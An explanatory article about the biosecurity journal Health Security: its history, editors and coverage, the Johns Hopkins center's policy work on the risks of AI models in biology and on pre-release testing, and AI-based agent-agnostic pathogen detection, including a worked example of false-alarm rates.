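# Health Security, the Johns Hopkins biosecurity journal, and its coverage of AI and biology

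## What is Health Security, and who runs it?

*Health Security* is a peer-reviewed journal, published every two months, about epidemics, biological weapons, disasters and other emergencies that threaten public health. Its editors work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research and policy group in Baltimore. D. A. Henderson, the physician who led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded the center in 1998. The journal's publisher is Mary Ann Liebert, which the academic publisher Sage bought in December 2024.

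The publisher's page for *Health Security* lists its intended readers as policymakers, researchers who study the safety of food and drugs, emergency managers, and specialists in homeland security or in preparing for public health emergencies. The center's *Call for Papers* for 2025 adds lawyers, agricultural experts, bioscientists, and drug and vaccine developers. Neither list includes people who build AI systems, so the journal's articles on AI are written mainly for health and security professionals.

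Biosecurity, in its narrow sense, means measures against the deliberate misuse, theft or accidental release of dangerous biological agents. Many people also use the word to include preparedness for epidemics of any origin, and one definition discussed in *Human security as biosecurity* even includes invasive species. Biosafety is the related task of protecting laboratory workers, the community and the environment.

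Dual-use research is intended to be beneficial, but its results could also help someone cause harm. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, trace the phrase "dual use dilemma" to a 2004 National Research Council report and argue that the label has never clearly identified which research needs extra scrutiny. Two kinds of AI have since widened the problem. Large language models learn mainly from text, and they answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predict or design biological molecules.

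### From *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism* to *Health Security*

The journal began at the start of 2003, little more than a year after the anthrax letters of 2001, as *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism: Biodefense Strategy, Practice, and Science*. Accounts of who started it differ slightly. WHO's *Dr Thomas V. Inglesby*, a biography of the present editor-in-chief, credits him with starting it, while the center's profile, *Tom Inglesby, MD*, says he helped establish it. Mary Ann Liebert's *Editorial Board* lists Tara O'Toole, who directed the center in 2003 with Inglesby as her deputy, as founding editor. Henderson founded the center, but the evidence that he edited the journal comes from much later. Powerbase's *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, a wiki entry that draws on the publisher's site as of November 2014, lists him and Inglesby as co-editors-in-chief.

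Inglesby was acting as editor by February 2003, within weeks of the launch, when he signed the *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) in that role alongside the editors of *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He was therefore considering what journals should do with research that others might misuse from the time of the first volume.

The center left Johns Hopkins that year. According to CIDRAP News' *Johns Hopkins biodefense experts head in new direction* (2003), O'Toole and Inglesby accepted an unsolicited offer from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), and all four full-time faculty members and 16 administrative staff went with them. They kept their main office in Baltimore and took the journal with them.

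Two years later Derek Averre, a security scholar at Birmingham University, reviewed the journal for *Times Higher Education*. It was then a quarterly that cost institutions $618 and individuals $352. His review, *A poorly parrot is not to be sneezed at* (Averre, 2005), described original papers of no more than 3,000 words, interviews with health and security officials, a digest of scientific and political news, and a page of revealing statistics. Averre thought the journal was a commendable effort, but he wanted an editorial setting out its own view. His main criticism was that almost all the contributors and board members were American.

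The journal last appeared under its old title in 2014, with volume 12, issue 6, according to Texas A&M University Libraries' *Biosecurity and bioterrorism*. It became *Health Security* with volume 13 in January/February 2015. The center said in PR Newswire's *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism Is Now Health Security* (2015) that the name changed because the field had broadened to include pandemics, natural disasters, foodborne outbreaks, and chemical and nuclear accidents.

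The announcement also listed recent events that the center offered as proof that preparedness mattered. Ebola was spreading in West Africa on an unprecedented scale. There had also been safety failures at federal laboratories that year. Workers found smallpox virus in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) exposed its own staff to anthrax and accidentally shipped a dangerous H5N1 influenza strain. The US government had also stopped funding some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The dispute over this research dated to September 2011, when scientists announced a modified H5N1 virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, as Vogel, Ozin and Suk (2015) recount in *Biosecurity and Dual-Use Research*.

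Apart from its name, the journal probably didn't change much in 2015. The seven areas of coverage that Powerbase copied from the publisher's site in late 2014, under the old title, match the publisher's later list for *Health Security* item by item. The journal seems to have moved beyond bioterrorism before it was renamed.

The center returned to the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health in January 2017, as the biodefense newsletter Pandora Report (2017) noted. The journal, which had started at Johns Hopkins, returned with it and kept the same publisher and editor-in-chief.

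On December 13, 2024, Sage announced that it had bought the journal's publisher, Mary Ann Liebert, Inc., along with its more than 100 journals, which would keep the Liebert name. The standards body NISO carried the statement as *Sage Acquires Mary Ann Liebert, Inc* (2024). According to California Digital Library's *Mary Ann Liebert Moves to Sage*, readers could open the Liebert journals on either company's website from January to the end of March 2026, after which the old addresses were to redirect to Sage's. A paper by Drake, Bahl and colleagues (2025), in the last issue of 2025, already has a permanent identifier with Sage's prefix instead of Liebert's.

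### Editors and board

Inglesby, a physician trained in infectious diseases, directs the center and edits the journal. The WHO biography, online in May 2026, still listed him as editor-in-chief. He also worked on the federal COVID-19 response, including as the White House's national coordinator for testing for a period in 2021–2022. The managing editor, Kathleen Fox, is the center's director of publications and joined it in April 2020, according to the center's *Support Staff* page. She still held the post in spring 2025.

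Below them, the center's own researchers do much of the editorial work. The Mary Ann Liebert masthead of April 2024 lists 25 associate editors from the center, from analysts to senior scholars. A decade earlier, the journal had 14 associate editors. Only three others on the 2024 masthead, listed as visiting associate editors, worked elsewhere. The center's staff therefore hold nearly every editorial position, which raises a fair question about editorial independence.

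The editorial board is a separate body. In April 2024, only five of its 44 members gave a Johns Hopkins affiliation, one of them at the center itself. The others included Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases; Michael Osterholm, a Minnesota epidemiologist; Gary Hart, a former US senator; and health officials from Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong.

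By then, Averre's complaint about an all-American board was somewhat less valid, since 12 of the 44 members worked outside the United States. Four of those 12 were already on the board in about 2014, according to Powerbase, and six of the eight members the editors added when the journal took its new name in 2015 came from other countries. The board's members were experts in medicine, public health, law, biodefense and government. None was listed as working at an AI company or in a computer science department.

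### Scope, articles and special features

The publisher's seven areas of coverage include advances that might help prevent epidemics, hospital planning for mass casualties, threats to agriculture, the role of the military and intelligence services, communication with the public, and law and ethics. By 2025 the center had added an eighth, on racism and social inequity in health security. AI is not on either version of the list, although the phrase "scientific, medical, and policy advancements" is broad enough to include it. In a call for papers on dangerous pathogens and high-level isolation, *Health Security* told authors that strictly clinical articles would not be appropriate.

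The journal accepts three main kinds of article. The center's 2025 calls limit commentaries to 2,500 words, case studies to 4,000 and original research articles to 5,000, excluding the abstract, tables, figures and references. The journal also accepts scholarly reviews and prints letters to the editor. The type of article matters when citing the journal, because a commentary presents an argument and may contain no new data.

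Many papers come in through special features, which are groups of papers on one theme published in the same issue. The center, sometimes with a partner, picks the theme and publishes a call for papers with a deadline and suggested questions. Manuscripts go through the ordinary submission system and peer review. A member of the center's staff usually oversees the feature. Crystal Watson, for example, was the topic editor for a feature on risk assessment in the January/February 2020 issue, which had a submission deadline of October 15, 2019.

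The center planned two features for 2025. For the first, marking 50 years since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, it asked for papers on the next 50 years of the 1972 treaty, which bans such weapons. The second covered indoor air quality and airborne disease, and its organizers said they especially wanted case studies with null results or implementation mistakes, which journals often have trouble attracting. Outside partners can also help organize features. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, joined the center in the 2023 call for Health Security's *Threat Agnostic Approaches to Biodefense and Public Health*, on ways to detect a threat without first identifying the agent. The journal also publishes supplements with partners, such as a collection on hospital isolation units from a national training center for special pathogens.

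This system gives the center's staff considerable influence over what the journal covers in depth. A call for papers on a subject they choose may draw a whole block of papers, while coverage of other subjects depends on what authors submit. None of the four calls described here mentions AI. The call on the weapons treaty comes closest, with a question about what happens as biology "leverages emerging capabilities that were previously independent of the life sciences".

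*Health Security* is a subscription journal, but readers without a subscription can still read many of its papers. At Texas A&M, only the university's authorized users can open the online edition, according to Texas A&M University Libraries' *Health security*. Six University of California campuses subscribe to a package of Liebert journals for 2025 to 2027. The California Digital Library kept that package separate from the university's larger agreement with Sage, so authors there could not use the Sage agreement to pay for open access in Liebert titles. Journal Metrics' *Health Security*, a profile that a journal-comparison website compiled from the open catalog OpenAlex, lists 374 open-access works over a span of up to ten years, about half of the journal's output in the past decade.

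### What the journal prints

The same profile gives the number of works for each year:

| Year | Works |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 58 |
| 2017 | 99 |
| 2018 | 65 |
| 2019 | 63 |
| 2020 | 109 |
| 2021 | 79 |
| 2022 | 77 |
| 2023 | 89 |
| 2024 | 68 |
| 2025 | 52 |

Output peaked in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic and had fallen by more than half by 2025, to the lowest figure in the series. With six issues a year, 52 works is eight or nine per issue. The counts come from an aggregator that uses OpenAlex data. They include everything in the catalog, even editorials and corrections, so they are a better guide to the trend than to the exact number of research papers. The 2025 figure may be too low, because a change of publisher can leave gaps in a catalog.

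OpenAlex classifies about 89 percent of the 313 works from 2021 to 2024 as articles and 10 percent as editorials. Its "article" category does not separate original research from other kinds of paper.

Disaster response and management is the largest topic in those four years, with 79 works, a quarter of the total. Global security and public health is second, with 43. Data-driven disease surveillance has 14, public health policy and education has 13, and vaccine coverage and hesitancy has 10. COVID-19 epidemiology, infection control, crisis communication, coronavirus testing, and chemical safety have between five and seven each. AI is not among the ten leading topics.

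The journal may still have published on AI. The ten topics account for at most 189 of the 313 works, and the other 124 or more could easily include a handful of AI papers. Software assigns the labels, and it might well put a commentary on AI and biological weapons under "Global Security and Public Health". It can also make mistakes. Journal Metrics lists molecular biology as one of the journal's subfields, an odd label for articles on hospital planning and emergency law. Timing matters too, since the center made AI and biotechnology a major subject only in 2023, halfway through the period.

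The center has since made that subject, which it calls AIxBio, one of its main areas of work. In June 2026, its *Focus Areas* page listed AIxBio under the program on opportunities and risks in the life sciences. The page listed the journal separately, under education and awareness, with the center's courses and newsletter.

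## What have the journal and its center published on the risks of AI in biology?

The journal took up this subject in 2020, three years before the center made AI and biotechnology a major part of its work. In *Assessing the risks posed by the convergence of artificial intelligence and biotechnology*, published in that year's third issue, O'Brien and Nelson (2020) asked what a sound risk assessment of the two fields together would need and how well existing frameworks provided it.

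### How O'Brien and Nelson approached the problem

"Assessing the Risks Posed by the Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology," a 2020 paper in Health Security, predicts that combining the two fields will bring large benefits, including precision medicine, better disease surveillance, new drugs and vaccines, and a faster response to emergencies. It also predicts new risks, and argues that health security specialists are unlikely to understand them by studying either field alone, because uncertainties multiply as technologies merge.

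That may be because assessing the combined risk requires estimating both how hard it is to turn a designed sequence into a living organism and whether a model's predictions hold for sequences unlike the ones it learned from. A microbiologist knows the first but may have little idea of the second, and a computer scientist is likely to have the opposite problem. An error in either estimate carries into the overall assessment.

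*Virologist Opinions* (Walsh and Gronvall, 2025) cites an AI model that predicts which mutations would let the COVID-19 virus escape immunity, and does so as accurately as some laboratory methods. Vaccine developers can use such forecasts. Someone hoping to cause harm might want them too, but would still have to make the virus. The added danger therefore depends on laboratory skill, equipment and how well the prediction holds up in practice, and no single discipline covers all three.

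O'Brien and Nelson first set out criteria that an assessment of AI and biotechnology should meet. They then judged three published risk-assessment frameworks, noting their strengths and limitations and applying them to examples from the two fields. Finally, they proposed a hybrid framework and made recommendations for assessing converging technologies in general. Their choice of a hybrid suggests they thought none of the three was good enough alone.

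A framework of this kind organizes judgments about risk, but people still have to make them, so two teams could use the same framework and reach different answers. This was still a problem four years later, in 2024, when *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* reported that analyses of AI in the life sciences differed widely in which risks and consequences they considered and in how well they could weigh risk against benefit, and that some were done without real experts in AI algorithms or in the biology concerned.

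Nelson returned to the subject at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In *Report launch*, Nelson and Rose warned that without a calibrated understanding, people could overstate the threats from AI in biology or fail to recognize them.

### What changed after 2020

O'Brien and Nelson wrote more than two years before ChatGPT, when most of the systems that worry biosecurity researchers today did not exist. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) describe the developments since then in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. Large language models such as GPT-4 began to help design and test biological and chemical research. Models trained on biological data grew at a similar pace, until developers could plausibly aim for general-purpose models of biology. Laboratories also began to let AI systems direct their robots.

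Some companies already combine these tools by offering chatbots that run protein-design software, so a person who could not operate the software alone can ask for a result in ordinary language. If such a system were also connected to a laboratory that takes instructions remotely, it might cover much of the path from idea to experiment. Assessors in 2020 had to work out how to assess AI and biotechnology together, and by 2025 they also had to consider how several kinds of AI worked together. Pannu and colleagues found that none of the small studies published so far had measured how such combinations changed the risk.

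### Where the center publishes on AI risk

The center's best-known papers on AI risk are in journals other than *Health Security*. "AI and biosecurity: The need for governance" appeared in *Science* in August 2024, and "AI could pose pandemic-scale biosecurity risks. Here's how to make it safer" appeared in *Nature* that November. *PLOS Computational Biology* published the paper by Pannu and colleagues on May 8, 2025. Four weeks later, Walsh and Gronvall published their paper in *Applied Biosafety*, which, like *Health Security*, is a Mary Ann Liebert journal.

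One likely reason is readership. Most of the people who would have to test biological AI models are the people who build them, and the journal's description of its audience doesn't include them. Propriety may be another reason, since Inglesby edits *Health Security* and co-wrote both the *Nature* article and the *PLOS* paper.

Much of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's work on AI and biology goes directly to governments. The center's running list of this work, *AIxBio*, has 13 policy documents from November 2023 to October 2025, many of them replies to federal agencies' requests for comment, and 12 publications and preprints from June 2024 to June 2026. Three of the 2026 titles concern risk: "Biological data governance in an age of AI" (February), "Risk-Based Categorization and Governance of Biological Data in AI Systems" (March) and "Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology: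 upstream risk-benefit reviews" (May). The list gives dates but no journals, so it is unclear from the list whether any of the three ran in *Health Security*. The list is also incomplete, since it omits the interviews by Walsh and Gronvall, although Gronvall works at the center.

The journal's call for papers for its planned feature on the Biological Weapons Convention included a question about emerging capabilities, which authors could address equally well with a paper on AI, gene synthesis, or laboratory automation.

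On the same page, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says that any governance of AI in biology should address at least two harms. The first is that a model could make it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories. The second is that a model could make it much easier to create new variants of pathogens or entirely new biological constructs. In both cases, the center is concerned with agents that could start a pandemic in people or its equivalent in animals or plants.

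### The case for testing models before release

To address that concern, Pannu and colleagues propose that developers and governments test biological AI models for dangerous capabilities before release, starting with capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic. They define biological AI models as models trained on large amounts of biological data, or able to manipulate it in a meaningful way, which includes the biological design tools described earlier. The authors are biosecurity researchers, a law professor and chemists, and two of them had helped build a system in which a language model carried out chemical research on its own.

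When the paper was written, most published biosecurity studies of AI had tested language models, each with its own assumptions about which threats mattered. Nobody had published an independent biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. More than 100 people, including two of the paper's authors, had signed a voluntary pledge to evaluate their systems before release. Many of the signers were academics who build such models. The pledge did not define the dangerous capabilities or specify how to test for them.

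Government rules were also limited. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10^23 computing operations. Developers later built genomic models above that threshold. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. The European Union's AI Act exempts models used only for scientific research.

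Pannu and colleagues start from the older debate on dual-use research, in which biologists and officials spent years working out which laboratory experiments deserve extra scrutiny. A US policy of May 2024 sorted these experiments into two categories. The first covers nine kinds of result, such as making a pathogen more harmful or harder to detect. The second covers four that bear directly on pandemics, including making a pathogen spread more easily among people. For each kind of result, Pannu and colleagues describe an AI capability that could help produce it. They propose that evaluators cover both categories but begin with the second.

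At the time, researchers had fully achieved and experimentally validated only one of the capabilities on the list: designing viral variants that evade existing immunity. Some had explored designing more toxic molecules on computers, and several other capabilities were under development.

The authors defend two choices in their proposal. The first is to test a model for capabilities instead of checking it against a list of dangerous pathogens. Modern biotechnology often moves parts of one organism into another, so a dangerous construct may match nothing on a list, and regulators who rely on lists may stop looking for new threats. This argument draws on an earlier National Academies report, whose panel thought it futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology. Lists do make rules easy to follow, and the authors would keep them for controlling access to whole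 organisms.

The other choice is to put pandemics first. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which focuses more on common, smaller accidents. They argue that a toxin or a pathogen that does not spread can hurt many people but is self-limiting, while a transmissible one may keep spreading until it strains health systems and governments impose severe restrictions. They also want the rules to leave most research alone, which a narrow focus makes easier.

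The proposal's practical side is less developed. Evaluators can give a language model a bank of questions, but a model that works on genetic sequences needs a computational task. The developers of Evo 2, a large genomic model, adapted ProteinGym, an existing performance benchmark, for this purpose. Pannu and colleagues want each test to have a threshold set in advance and a response if the model crosses it. A developer might keep certain data out of training, try to remove dangerous knowledge afterward, or restrict who can use the model. Pannu and colleagues compare this with AI companies' policies at the time. OpenAI's top risk level referred to specific abilities, such as helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat. Anthropic's test, as they describe it, measured whether a model improved accuracy on bioweapons questions by 25 percent over using Google alone, and Anthropic had not published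 the questions.

Companies kept their evaluations private because the questions might help an attacker. That secrecy is a problem for standard tests because outsiders could not check or reuse the evaluations. The paper suggests secure channels through which developers could share evaluations with one another and with governments.

They also identify a shortage of data that holds the models back. Scientists have collected huge numbers of genetic sequences and protein structures, but far less information on what those sequences do in a living system. Governments are now paying to produce more of this functional data, and Pannu and colleagues advise them to work out rules for it at the same time. If the shortage is as important as they think, controls on a small number of sensitive datasets could limit what a model learns, which would somewhat reduce the reliance on testing at the end. The center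 returned to the subject of rules for such data in two of its 2026 papers.

### What virologists would accept as evidence

Walsh and Gronvall began with the scientists whose work such rules would affect, and were worried that badly designed rules could hold back useful research without reducing the danger much. Between May and July 2024 they interviewed 21 people over Zoom, usually for about 45 minutes. They analyzed 20 of the interviews, leaving out one with an epidemiologist who had little hands-on experience of virology. The remaining 20 people came from 17 American institutions, and 19 of them were academic virologists.

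The sample was small and partly self-selected. Walsh and Gronvall contacted 84 people, and 54 never replied. They found most of their candidates through published papers on virology policy, which might have favored people with strong opinions about regulation. Yet very few interviewees knew much about the current policy debate on AI and biology, and most had not heard of methods such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model. After the first few interviews, Walsh and Gronvall replaced their questions on evaluation methods with a simpler one about what evidence would show that an AI model could design a novel pathogen.

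Many of the virologists first objected to the question, because "novel" could mean either a slightly changed version of a known virus or something with a function never seen before. The 2024 US policy already contained this ambiguity. It used similar wording when it encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee AI models that could design new agents.

Once they set the definition aside, those who answered wanted laboratory data, and none thought computer results alone would be enough. A few said they might ask for less as proven examples accumulated. But those who answered also saw serious risk and little benefit in making a suspected new pathogen just to check whether an AI model was right, especially if the model's main purpose had nothing to do with pathogens. Another country could also mistake such a test for weapons research.

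Several of them also asked why AI would be better than nature at making pathogens more dangerous, when scientists cannot do it routinely. Others saw no reason for an attacker to use AI, since biology already offers dangerous options and is unpredictable anyway. They were even more doubtful that a chatbot could help a novice write a detailed experimental plan. Almost none wanted to put any computer experiment off limits, and some reasoned that the real hazard comes with the laboratory work, which biosafety rules already cover.

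Their other worries about AI included faked data, confident wrong answers, and a generation of scientists who might rely on the tools and lose the ability to work out why an experiment had failed. These concerns rarely come up in the debate over weapons.

Walsh and Gronvall concluded that governments should settle how to assess risks and benefits before deciding on specific restrictions. They cautioned that the study was not designed to measure agreement and that its results may not apply to virologists abroad or to scientists outside universities. Most of the interviewees did not use AI routinely in their research, and many expected to change their minds. The interviews also record virologists' views of the tools available in mid-2024, more than two years ago, so they are weak evidence about today's models.

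### How far the two positions conflict

The two papers came out within a month of each other, both with authors from the center, and neither involved testing a model. They give governments different advice. Pannu and colleagues, building on earlier policy, argue for standard tests now, with consequences attached. Walsh and Gronvall, whose paper reports opinions, think it may be too early for specific measures.

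Pannu and colleagues agree that the main technical obstacle is testing. They say the only way to know whether a designed sequence works is to make it and test it, and that doing this with a dangerous design could cause an accident. They hope laboratories can instead use what the US government has called "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which test the same skill on something harmless. If a model can reliably improve a harmless protein in some respect, it may be able to do the same for a dangerous one. It is unclear how well one predicts the other, and no standards for such tests had yet been agreed.

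Much of the remaining disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof. The virologists described the evidence that would convince them, as scientists, that a model has a certain ability. A regulator deciding whether to delay a release may reasonably act on less evidence, particularly when the possible harm is a pandemic and a developer cannot take back published model weights. That favors testing before release. But the virologists' objection still matters in deciding how to act on the results, because a threshold based on computer scores alone could restrict a useful model whose designs would fail in the laboratory, or pass one whose designs would work.

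The virologists' general skepticism is harder to defend in its strongest form, that computer design adds nothing to what nature can do. Researchers had already used AI to design viral variants that evade immunity and had confirmed the result by experiment. This is a much narrower achievement than designing a pathogen that spreads and causes disease, and it was the only validated entry on the list that Pannu and colleagues drew up.

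## What has the journal published on using AI against biological threats?

The *Health Security* papers that deal most directly with AI as a defense, published mainly in 2024 and 2025, are about detection, especially of dangerous pathogens and toxins that nobody has seen before. They start from Pannu and colleagues' complaint about how AI models are tested, that a list of known dangers leaves out new ones.

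The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has written about other defensive uses elsewhere. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* (Adalja, Pannu and Inglesby, 2026), published in *Open Forum Infectious Diseases*, discusses how AI could speed up the development of medical countermeasures such as drugs and vaccines. The center also lists "AIxBio: Opportunities to Strengthen Health Security" under both August 2024 and February 2026, without naming a journal.

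### Why lists miss new threats

Governments have organized much of their biodefense around lists of known agents. Leiser, Hobbs and colleagues pointed out in *Beyond the List* (2021) that the US Select Agents and Toxins list consists of agents that past programs had weaponized or that had caused great harm in natural outbreaks. Ordinary laboratory tests are also designed to find known agents. A PCR test copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect, so it works only if someone already knows which stretch to look for. Antibody tests need an antibody that binds to a particular target. Both kinds of test could miss a new virus, or a known one that someone has altered in the right place.

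The usual example is COVID-19, caused by a virus that was on none of the lists before the outbreak, although scientists had warned about coronaviruses (Lin, Torres and colleagues, 2024, *Computational and Systems Biology Advances to Enable Bioagent Agnostic Signatures*). In 2018, before the pandemic, the National Academies of Sciences called overreliance on the Select Agent list a "systematic weakness" in American biodefense, according to *PRIMED for the Future*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

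### From a sample to a decision

Agent-agnostic detection means looking for a threat's features or effects without matching it to a list. Many of the journal's papers call it "threat agnostic". Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Threat-Agnostic Biodefense* describes it as replacing the question "What is it?" with "Is it harmful, and how harmful is it?"

The process begins with a sample, such as blood, a nasal swab, an air filter or wastewater. A laboratory measures the sample as broadly as it can. It might use metagenomic sequencing, which reads fragments of all the genetic material present, or it might measure a patient's response, such as which immune cells are active. A model compares those measurements with patterns it has learned and scores how unusual or dangerous the sample looks. A person then reviews the samples the model flags and decides whether to order more tests, warn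 hospitals or do nothing.

The model can be trained in two main ways. If it is trained only on normal samples, it needs no examples of the threat, but it will flag anything unusual, including rare but harmless microbes. If it is trained on labeled examples of harmful and harmless agents, it can estimate danger directly, but only for new agents that resemble the old ones in some way it has learned to detect.

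In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm imagines a system that sequences billions of genetic fragments a day from airplane wastewater. A model trained on several months of earlier data would scan them and pick out a few hundred for closer inspection.

*Challenges and Opportunities in Pathogen Agnostic Sequencing for Public Health Surveillance* (Morton, Creppage and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from a US military surveillance program. Morton and colleagues explain that laboratories usually turn to pathogen-agnostic sequencing when they want to know about everything living in a sample or when a narrower test fails, perhaps because the pathogen has evolved or lacks a good reference genome. Falling costs have helped move sequencing from research into routine public health work.

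But broad measurement alone doesn't make detection agent-agnostic. Lin and colleagues point out that laboratories almost always compare the fragments with reference genomes, so the analysis still depends on a list of known agents. Without a reference, software has to piece the genome together from scratch. That is hard with the short fragments most sequencers produce, and harder still with wastewater, which contains many organisms.

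### The special feature

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the center issued a call for papers for Health Security that closed on March 31, 2023. They asked how far the technology had come, which legal, policy and technical gaps remained, how best to use data, and how the approach would change public health and national security work. They hoped early study of an unknown agent could show how it spreads, which organs it attacks and which existing drugs might work against it. They also suggested less technical topics, including whether clinicians would need new skills and whether such a system might be more vulnerable to disinformation.

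The organizers planned to publish the feature in 2023, but it ran in two parts in the first two issues of 2024. The January/February issue included the paper by Morton and colleagues and one on state and local health agencies. The paper by Lin and colleagues appeared in the next issue.

The organizers were not neutral about the idea. *Beyond the List* proposed the approach in 2021, and four of the five people who wrote it worked at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Two of those four also co-wrote the paper by Lin and colleagues. So even with peer review, the feature is probably a better guide to what supporters think is missing than to whether the approach is worth its cost.

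Commercial interest is another reason for care. Knight and Sureka, who wrote *A New Paradigm for Threat Agnostic Biodetection* (2024), work at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a biosecurity business. They make the sensible point that a laboratory that enriches its samples for the signals it wants can filter out an unknown organism before anyone sees it, and they propose eventually sequencing everything first. They also write that AI tools "are or will be able to" identify threats, determine whether someone has manipulated them, suggest where they came from and predict how they will spread. That wording makes it hard to tell which of these abilities existed in 2024.

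### The immune system as a sensor

Lin and colleagues, who had posted a preprint in October 2023, wrote a commentary on "bioagent-agnostic signatures", sets of measurements that reliably show what an infection or toxin is doing to its host without prior knowledge of the agent. They propose using signatures alongside lists of known agents, because comparing a sample with a reference works better when the sample's identity is known.

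Lin and colleagues mainly propose using the human immune response. The body makes receptors that can bind to a huge range of molecules, then removes the ones that react to its own tissue. Those that remain should recognize foreign material, including material the body has never encountered. Lin and colleagues suggest building an artificial "immune system on a chip" that would react to unknown samples in a similar way. A program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the US military's research funder, has already produced technology that uses the reactions of living cells to tell harmful bacteria from harmless ones.

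Many things provoke an immune response, so inflammation can be a sign of infection, cancer or an autoimmune disease. Lin and colleagues therefore want laboratories to measure each sample in several ways and models to combine the results. An organism's genes, for example, show which processes it could carry out, while its proteins show which ones are active.

Most of the commentary is about why models can't yet do this well. One reason is that, as of 2023, there was no public model of a healthy immune system to compare patients with, because researchers have mostly collected samples from people who were already ill. Age and obesity also change immune markers, so a useful baseline would need data from many kinds of healthy people, tracked over time.

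Measurements also vary for reasons unrelated to disease. In an example from Lin and colleagues, five researchers at a University of Texas at El Paso laboratory each measured the share of one type of immune cell in an identical sample three times. The results varied widely, even among measurements by the same researcher, although laboratories have used the method for decades. This variation is a serious problem for machine learning because, if one facility processes all the samples from sick people and another processes all those from healthy people, a model may learn to recognize the facility instead of the disease.

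Good records would help researchers correct for such differences, but records are often poor. One large public database of protein measurements describes whole studies instead of individual runs, so an outsider may be unable to tell which file came from which sample. Different databases also use different names for the same gene or protein.

The last gap is in computing. Research software usually works on a complete dataset, while a surveillance system constantly receives new data and has to process it at reasonable cost. Lin and colleagues thought the statistical models of the time could not do this.

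The commentary presents no new data apart from the cell-counting example, and it doesn't describe building or testing a detector. It is most useful as a list of engineering problems. Several of them, especially the missing baseline, would take years of sample collection to fix, no matter how good the models became.

### Wearable sensors

In *Threat Agnostic Approach to Epidemic Management Using Continuous Remote Patient Monitoring*, Eisenkraft (2024), a physician at the Hebrew University and in the Israeli military's medical corps, proposes a way to avoid part of the baseline problem. People would wear sensors that continuously track the heart, circulation and breathing. Machine learning would determine what is normal for each wearer and flag departures from it, so nobody would need to define a normal value for the whole population.

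His evidence comes from earlier studies that he helped carry out. In one, sensors and machine learning detected changes in people with influenza before they had symptoms. In others, the system warned that patients with heart disease, pneumonia or sepsis were likely to get worse, several days before their medical teams knew. These results support the idea that the sensors can detect illness early, but they don't show that the sensors could detect an unknown pathogen in a large population of mostly healthy people, which is much harder.

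Eisenkraft also hopes the system could identify specific agents, but he offers no evidence that each one produces its own pattern, as this would require. In another of his studies, the same kind of sensor detected people's reactions to a COVID-19 vaccine, so a mass vaccination campaign might look like an outbreak unless the system accounted for it.

### Machine learning for environmental samples

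In *Harnessing Machine Learning for Agnostic Biodetection* (June 2025), Sandholtz, Valdes and colleagues look at detecting biological agents in the environment, which could in principle give an earlier warning than a sensor on a patient, which can only react once somebody is ill. Their 14-page article systematically reviews existing machine learning platforms and discusses the work still needed to adapt them. They favor machine learning because it can find complex patterns across several kinds of data and has already proved useful in health care and defense.

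*PRIMED for the Future* covers the same topics for the Department of Homeland Security, in wording so similar that it is probably an earlier version of the work. It focuses on deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered networks, applied to raw or lightly processed data. Suitable inputs include genetic sequences, images, text and spectra, which record how a material interacts with light or how its molecules break apart. Researchers had also begun using language models to predict what biological molecules do, and the Livermore team expected larger models to be better starting points for detection. General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, so this part of the assessment is probably the most outdated.

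According to the Livermore report, the main obstacle was that developers had built most of these tools for medicine and few for environmental detection. A hospital can usually check a model's result by finding out whether the patient has the disease. But when an air filter picks up an odd sequence, there may be no patient to check, which makes it hard to train a model and measure its errors.

### Why most alarms would be false

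Lin and colleagues call for models with "high precision and recall". Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real threats that it catches. When a threat is very rare, a detector can have very high recall but very low precision.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a surveillance system tests 1,000,000 samples a year and 10 of them contain a dangerous new agent. The detector catches 99 percent of real threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless samples.

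| | Samples | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | about 10 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. The general formula, where *p* is the share of samples that are dangerous, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of harmless samples the detector flags, is:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Because *p* is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on *f*. If the developers cut false alarms to 1 in 10,000 harmless samples without changing recall, about 1 alarm in 11 would be real. Overall accuracy is misleading here because a device that never raised an alarm would be right 99.999 percent of the time.

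Checking every alarm with a different test that has the same error rates would leave about 100 false alarms and nearly all the real ones, but only if the two tests make different mistakes. If a bad influenza season triggers false alarms in both, the second test will mostly repeat the first one's errors. This is a good argument for combining different kinds of measurement, as Lin and colleagues propose.

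The missing baseline matters here too. To be reasonably confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless samples, its developers would need to test about 30,000 of them without a false alarm. Those samples would also have to resemble the ones the detector will analyze in use, in every season and place.

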